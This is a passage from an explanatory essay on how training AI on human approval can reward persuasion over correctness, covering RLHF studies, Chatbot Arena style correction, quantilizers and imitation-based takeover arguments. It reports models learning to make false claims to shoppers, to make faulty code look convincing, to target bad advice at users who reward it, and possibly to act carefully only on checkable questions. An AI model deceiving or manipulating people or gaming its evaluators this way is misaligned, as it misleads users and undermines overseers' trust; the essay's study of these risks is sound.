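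The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. They scored each decision from −1 to 1, with −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| Assistant trained on | Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | Rating afterwards | Score for the decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
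| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, shoppers rated the two assistants about equally. Filtering on those ratings could not have separated the honest assistant from the dishonest one, even though the difference was large and shoppers noticed it as soon as they learned what they had bought.

The effect is probably smaller outside the shop. Liang and colleagues also looked for four kinds of misleading language, including vague qualifiers and statements that are literally true but create a false impression. After training, these increased by 27% to 58% in the shop, but only by 8% to 10% in a broader collection of 2,400 scenarios. Another language model counted them, and human raters often disagreed with each other about what was misleading. The finding about false claims in the shop is more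 reliable because those claims can be checked against the specifications.

Delayed ratings suit any question where the user eventually finds out whether the answer was right. A forum could invite readers to vote on the duplicate-rows reply the next day, after they had run the command. Delayed ratings are less useful for advice whose results take years to appear, or for political opinions, where many people never learn that they were wrong. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but it only helps if the simulation is accurate.

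### Checks that do not need an audience

In some subjects, a computer can check the answer instead of the audience. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, and a program then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Confident prose can't make up for a gap in the proof, because the program checks only the formal steps. AI's strongest advances in mathematics in 2026 came with computer-checked proofs and did not depend on audience votes. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but this is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

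Tests of computer code are weaker, because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. In the programming experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests made its faulty programs more convincing. When the researchers rewarded it for passing the full set instead, it wrote correct programs more often, and the judges' confidence in its programs became more accurate.

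The table below shows what this means for filters, assuming that 40% of a batch of programs work and that each filter keeps 90% of the working ones. The rates for human judges are from the experiment, and the last row uses an invented rate for a thorough set of tests.

| Filter | Faulty programs it accepts | Share of kept programs that work |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges, original model's programs | 29.6% | 67% |
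| Human judges, trained model's programs | 47.9% | 56% |
| A thorough set of tests | 5% | 92% |

With no filter, 40% of the programs would work. The judges therefore still help after the training, but much less than before. Tests remain just as useful when a program looks more convincing, though a model can learn to exploit cases they leave out.

On the example site, a developer could run each reply's command on several test tables and discard the replies that fail, much as DeepSeek discarded reasoning that led to wrong answers. The developer could then use votes to choose among the replies that passed. Readers' taste for clear writing would do little harm at that stage and might do some good. A developer who first kept only the top 1% by votes might have few working replies left to choose from. Testing replies also skews the collection towards questions that a computer can check, such as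 whether a command deletes duplicates, and away from questions such as whether a company should move to a different database.

### Expert checks and corrections for style

Where no mechanical test exists, a developer can pay experts to check the answers, but they need enough time as well as expertise. The judges in the programming experiment could all write Python, yet in ten minutes they missed nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs. Checking every example carefully would often cost too much, but a sample is affordable. If experts check 200 randomly chosen answers that a vote filter has kept, they can estimate the share that is correct to within about seven percentage points. This measures how often the filter fails but doesn't remove the wrong answers, so it helps only if the developer acts on what the experts find. OpenAI did not do that before releasing the GPT-4o update.

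A cheaper approach is to estimate how much of an answer's success comes from its style and subtract it. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied this to the site's votes. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β, chosen so that the differences in strength predict who wins. The corrected version adds a term for style:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ × z))

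z measures the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly voters respond to it. For length, z starts from the difference in tokens divided by the total. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 give 0.33, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. The researchers made similar adjustments for headings, bold text and lists. Since the formula accounts for style separately, β should be closer to a model's strength apart from style.

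Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the method to emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. These win rates are not adjusted for length or subject. In the full model, the coefficient for length was more than five times the coefficient for any tone, and emojis made almost no difference.

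One case suggests that the correction can detect deliberate attempts to please voters. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking after the adjustment for style and tone. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. By late October 2026 the style-corrected ranking was the site's default view, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

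Neither analysis compared the corrected ranking with an independent measure of correctness, so the evidence that the method isolates competence is indirect. The correction can also remove too much. Li and colleagues point out that an answer which explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, in which case the correction treats some of its quality as style. It also misses any kind of appeal that nobody has measured. Correcting for length, for example, would not catch an invented statistic, which takes up no more room than a real one, or the shop assistant's false claim about a television, which could be shorter than the truth.

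A developer could use the same method on forum votes, by predicting each answer's score from its length, layout, tone and time of posting and then keeping the answers that scored higher than predicted. This should reduce the most obvious forms of appeal in the training data. However, the published evidence is about ranking models, not training them on corrected votes. If a developer repeatedly selected for the corrected score, the model could learn whatever forms of appeal the correction did not remove.

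### From questions with answers to questions without

These repairs don't apply directly to philosophy, or to any other question whose answer nobody can check. They could still help if a model's habits on checkable questions carry over. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by Carl Shulman to train several advanced models to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simple theories. Developers would test the models on mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the best one about philosophy. But the way of reasoning that works best in those subjects may not work best in philosophy, particularly if answering moral questions depends on starting with the right intuitions.

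Developers could also treat approval as a warning sign. On questions with known answers, they could penalise a model most heavily for wrong answers that judges liked, in the hope of making it less persuasive when it is wrong about other things too. But the model might learn which questions have known answers and be careful only with those. The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to give bad advice only to the few users who rewarded it, so a model could plausibly learn to recognise checkable questions.

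*RLHS* offers a little evidence that honesty learned in one setting can carry over to others. After training the models only in the simulated shop, the researchers gave them standard tests on other subjects. On a set of hallucination tests, where higher is better, the original model averaged 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the one trained on delayed ratings 0.50. Sycophancy also fell slightly with delayed ratings and rose slightly with immediate ones. But all the hallucination tests had known answers, so they can't show how the model would behave on a question whose answer nobody could check.

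## Whether staying close to human behaviour limits the harm

When nobody can check a model's answers, a developer might still hope to limit the damage by keeping its behaviour close to human behaviour. People often mislead each other, but their forum posts have not destroyed civilisation, and a model that faithfully copied those people presumably wouldn't destroy it either.

### The case that imitators are safe

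Cohen and Hutter argue that staying close to human behaviour limits the most extreme harm, human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. A model that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so a more advanced imitator should be less likely to do this. Cohen and Hutter are much more worried about reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, because developers train those to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

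History is poor evidence about what people would do if they had the power to take over the world, because part of the reason nobody has done it is that nobody could. An AI that imitates people and has only human abilities couldn't do it either, but its safety would come from that weakness. A model that became far more persuasive than any person would lose some of that protection.

Most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer involve a part of the model that pursues its own goals, but two others bear more directly on persuasion. The first, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that an imitator might learn to "achieve X in the best possible way" instead of "achieve X as a person would", because the former is often a simpler idea. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all its data, and that even very thorough human effort, such as agonising for hours over the wording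 of a paper, looks nothing like optimal planning.

Filtering by votes slightly weakens the argument that staying close to human behaviour limits the harm. Every remaining example won approval, so "write what this audience upvotes" describes all of them. But popular posts still have plenty of human flaws, and a model that predicts them well has to reproduce those too. Imitation is therefore a better safeguard against extreme strategies than against a general habit of pleasing readers.

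The second objection is based on a short story by Gwern Branwen. An imitator might conclude that its recent actions belong to a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue as such stories usually do. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story wouldn't contain a plan that would work in reality. This is a good answer for world domination but a weaker one for persuasion, because a novelist can write a demagogue's speech that moves real readers.

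The 2019 LessWrong discussion about imitating humans began with a more practical proposal to record how a group of happy, cooperative people responded at a computer, train a model on the recordings, and run many fast copies of it. The hope was that enough copies could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. One contributor replied that people are fairly harmless when they have little power over others, but often harmful when they have a lot. Others worried that a half-trained imitator might improve its predictions by becoming smarter instead of more human, and end up with alien values. But a model can flatter and mislead people without great power or alien values, because the people it copies already flatter and mislead others.

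Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that accounts for uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do. It keeps many models of the demonstrator and uses the ones that have predicted well so far. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives. Suppose one model gives two replies probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives them 50% each. The imitator then sends the first reply 50% of the time and the second 40% of the time, and the demonstrator chooses the reply in the remaining 10%.

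They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability also has an upper limit with the imitator in charge, and that the imitator asks for help less often over time. In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to a travel agency's fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run. Only about three in eight steps needed a recommendation, so it asked for help on roughly 4% of those steps.

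This kind of safety doesn't extend to every system that starts from imitation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that the penalty that keeps today's leading chatbots close to a predictive model does not reliably control an advanced agent trained on reward.

### A limit on harms that are rare among people

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way for an AI to do better than people while limiting the harm. Her "quantilizer" ranks the actions a person might take by some score and picks at random from the top fraction q, giving more weight to actions people are more likely to take. An exact approval-filtered imitator is a quantilizer that uses votes as the score.

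Let p(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which is zero or more. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes the same action. Since Q(a) is never more than p(a)/q,

expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary human behaviour

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of picking from the top-scoring 1% of behaviour, which does at most 100 times as much harm, on average, as ordinary behaviour. The limit holds even if the score is worthless, so a developer doesn't have to trust the voters.

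Taylor also proved that no other method can get a higher expected score with the same guarantee. If a method were more than 1/q times as likely as people to take some action, all the harm might lie in that action, and the limit would fail. The best method is therefore 1/q times as likely as people to take the top-scoring actions, and it never takes the rest. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this the important part of the work. It suits cases where developers know a safe way to behave but can say little about what the harms would be.

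The table applies the limit to seriously manipulative posts.

| Share of human posts that are manipulative | Most it can be after keeping the top 25% | Most it can be after keeping the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 50 | 8% | No limit |
| 1 in 5 | 80% | No limit |

If 1 human post in 50 is manipulative and the filter keeps the top 1%, the formula gives a maximum share of 200%, so every post the filter keeps could be manipulative. The formula gives the worst case. If votes had nothing to do with manipulation, the share would stay at about 1 in 50.

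The guarantee is therefore useful against harms that are rare among people, such as a post that talks a stranger into violence. It is less useful against flattery, exaggeration and one-sided arguments, which are much more common. To guarantee that at most 1% of the top 1% of posts were manipulative, a developer would need a forum where at most 1 in 10,000 of all posts were. Few forums could meet that standard if mild manipulation counted.

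Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tried the method on three simulated control tasks where the score differed from the real goal. For example, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, while the goal was to stay up and move ahead. Reinforcement learning agents got high scores but did badly at the real goals, and quantilizers beat them on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, keeping the top 1% helped a lot with hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of these was video pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Quantilizers may have done worse at pinball partly because keeping 1% of the 380 recorded games leaves about four to learn from.

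### When the same words do more harm

The derivation assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it, which is often false for text. The sentence "I ran this on my own database and it worked" is usually true when a person writes it but false when a model copies it, as with the invented evidence in the LessWrong anecdote. A model could therefore match human writing perfectly and still tell far more lies than people do, and a limit based on how often people lie doesn't cover those extra lies.

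The limit also assumes that the model gives each answer as often as it learned to. A low sampling temperature can make the most common answer more than 1/q times as likely.

A third difficulty is estimating the average harm of human behaviour. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm of an action has no upper limit. Strictly, the guarantee only requires the average to be finite, but if most of the harm comes from a few disastrous actions, a developer can't estimate that average from an ordinary sample of posts.

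Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* derives the same method from a weaker assumption, that the score doesn't overrate ordinary actions by much on average. Votes could meet this condition across a forum and still be badly wrong about the most popular posts. The condition also has to hold for the answers people actually write, so it doesn't help if readers routinely overrate charming ones.

### One model with millions of readers

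The guarantee limits the average harm per action, so total harm grows with the number of actions. Suppose a forum gets 100,000 posts a day and 1 in 10,000 is manipulative, or ten a day. A chatbot that writes 100 million replies a day would send 10,000 manipulative ones even at this human rate, and a million if it reached the guarantee's limit of 1 in 100.

People's attempts to persuade each other can also cancel out. Suppose half the persuasive posts on a forum favour one side of a referendum and half favour the other, so together they barely change the result. If most people who upvote posts there support the same side, a filter for upvotes may keep only that side's posts, and a model trained on them will push all its readers the same way. The harm from the ordinary posts was close to zero, and so is 100 times that harm, yet the filtered model could affect the result.

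Taylor's derivation excludes this case because it doesn't let good and bad effects cancel out. Carey proves that if the effects missing from the score can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating everyone, with no filter, has any guarantee.

Long conversations cause a different problem. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where one decision follows another. If a model picks each message from the top quarter, each message is at most four times as likely as it would be from a person, but a sequence of ten messages can be 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. A ten-message manipulation that appears in one in 10 million human conversations could then appear in about one in ten of the model's. The factor stays at four if the harm adds up message by message, but manipulation often doesn't work that way, because a person may spend nine harmless messages winning someone's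 trust and exploit it in the tenth.

A developer can avoid this by selecting whole conversations, as in the British persuasion study. The factor of four then applies to the complete exchange. Forum votes are less suitable, since readers usually vote on one reply at a time.

Imperfect copying also gets worse over many steps, because one mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstrator ever faced. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell that the errors of a simple imitator over T steps can grow as fast as

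T² × error rate per step

An imitator that makes one error per 10,000 steps in familiar situations could average up to one error per 100-step task, because mistakes can lead to further mistakes. If they didn't, it would average one error per 100 tasks. The imitator that asks for help is designed for this problem, but a chatbot with millions of users has no demonstrator available to ask.

### What the limit costs in ability

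The limit applies to good actions too. If one human answer in a billion contains the cure for a disease, an imitator of the top 1% will write it at most once in 10 million answers. The guarantee exists because the model can't make unlikely actions much more common, and that includes unlikely actions the developer wants.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. The post also argues that the method uses too much computing power for what it gains. Picking the best of about 100 samples takes 100 times the computing power for one answer, but is only as selective as halving the options between six and seven times. One commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour, and that unsafe training data is the more important danger.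 This danger applies to persuasion, since human writing is full of manipulation.

If a computer can check the answers, a developer could have the imitator write 10 million of them and test each one. This selects far more strictly than taking the top 1%, so the guarantee no longer helps, but it selects answers for being right rather than for being liked. Without such a test, the developer would need someone who could recognise the cure among 10 million answers.

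Speed is another possible gain. *When to use quantilization* suggests that imitating human reasoning can basically make it faster but not better. Faster human-level work would still be valuable. But AI's lead over the elite debaters came mostly from the speed and length of its replies, so a model that is superhuman only in speed can be superhuman at persuasion.

### Whether an imitator can keep learning

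In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that pure imitation limits a model's abilities much more. A person who spends 20 years in a new career develops new ways of thinking that build on earlier ones. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate someone as they are today, or as they will be after a month of studying an existing branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the process of learning well enough to spend years building a new field.

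Byrnes gives the example of a model that watches another program learn the video game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. The program improves by changing its weights, the adjustable numbers in its network. The imitator's weights are fixed once training ends, so it would have to reproduce a million steps of change using only its temporary calculations. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but he thinks a practical one could not. He argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning program would learn is to run it, and then the learning no longer comes from imitation.

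Some commenters replied that a model can write notes to itself and read them later. Byrnes imagines a model trained without any linear algebra and then given a textbook on it. Each sentence depends on concepts the model doesn't have, and it has to make sense of them from scratch every time it produces a token. Its own notes would be as hard for it to understand as the textbook. The main critic answered that a model could learn to write explanations it can absorb quickly, and that the stored results of processing earlier text work much like updated weights. The critic agreed that current models are bad at this.

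Nobody in the exchange had run the linear algebra experiment, and today's leading systems can't settle the question because they aren't pure imitators.

A developer could also keep updating the imitator's weights. If the new examples are fresh human work, the model remains an imitator, but it learns only what people have already discovered. If the new examples are the model's own most popular answers, the training repeatedly selects for approval, and the limit of 1/q applies only to the first round.

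If Byrnes is right, the restriction probably limits competence more than persuasion. Discovering a new field takes years of building concepts, while changing someone's mind about a tax policy mostly takes existing facts and familiar techniques. So a pure imitator could fall well short of the best scientists and still match or beat the best persuaders. That would support claim (c), that competence doesn't keep pace, at least for the hardest kinds of work.

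### Measuring competence and persuasion together

A model could in principle be modestly superhuman in both competence and appeal. In the earlier selection example, the average answer in the top 1% was within the human range for both. Greater consistency or speed could take the model beyond that range, and a developer would have to measure how far beyond it the model went in each.

Researchers can measure whether a model changes people's views on contested moral questions, but not whether its judgment on them is superhuman. A developer could therefore show that the model's persuasiveness had stayed within a chosen limit, but not that its competence had kept up with its persuasiveness.

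On questions with known answers, a fair test would compare the model with the same group of people on how often each was right and how often each convinced listeners when arguing for a wrong answer. Schoenegger's quiz trial came close, since the persuaders argued for both right and wrong answers. The model should also write at the length and speed that real users will get, since both affect how persuasive it is.

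Developers can run the competence tests themselves, but an outside body is better placed to run the persuasion trials because developers have a commercial interest in users liking their models. The trials need volunteers, control groups and follow-up surveys. The UK's AI Security Institute has already taken part in such research. It or a similar body would need access to the model before release, and the developer would need to agree in advance what result would stop the release.
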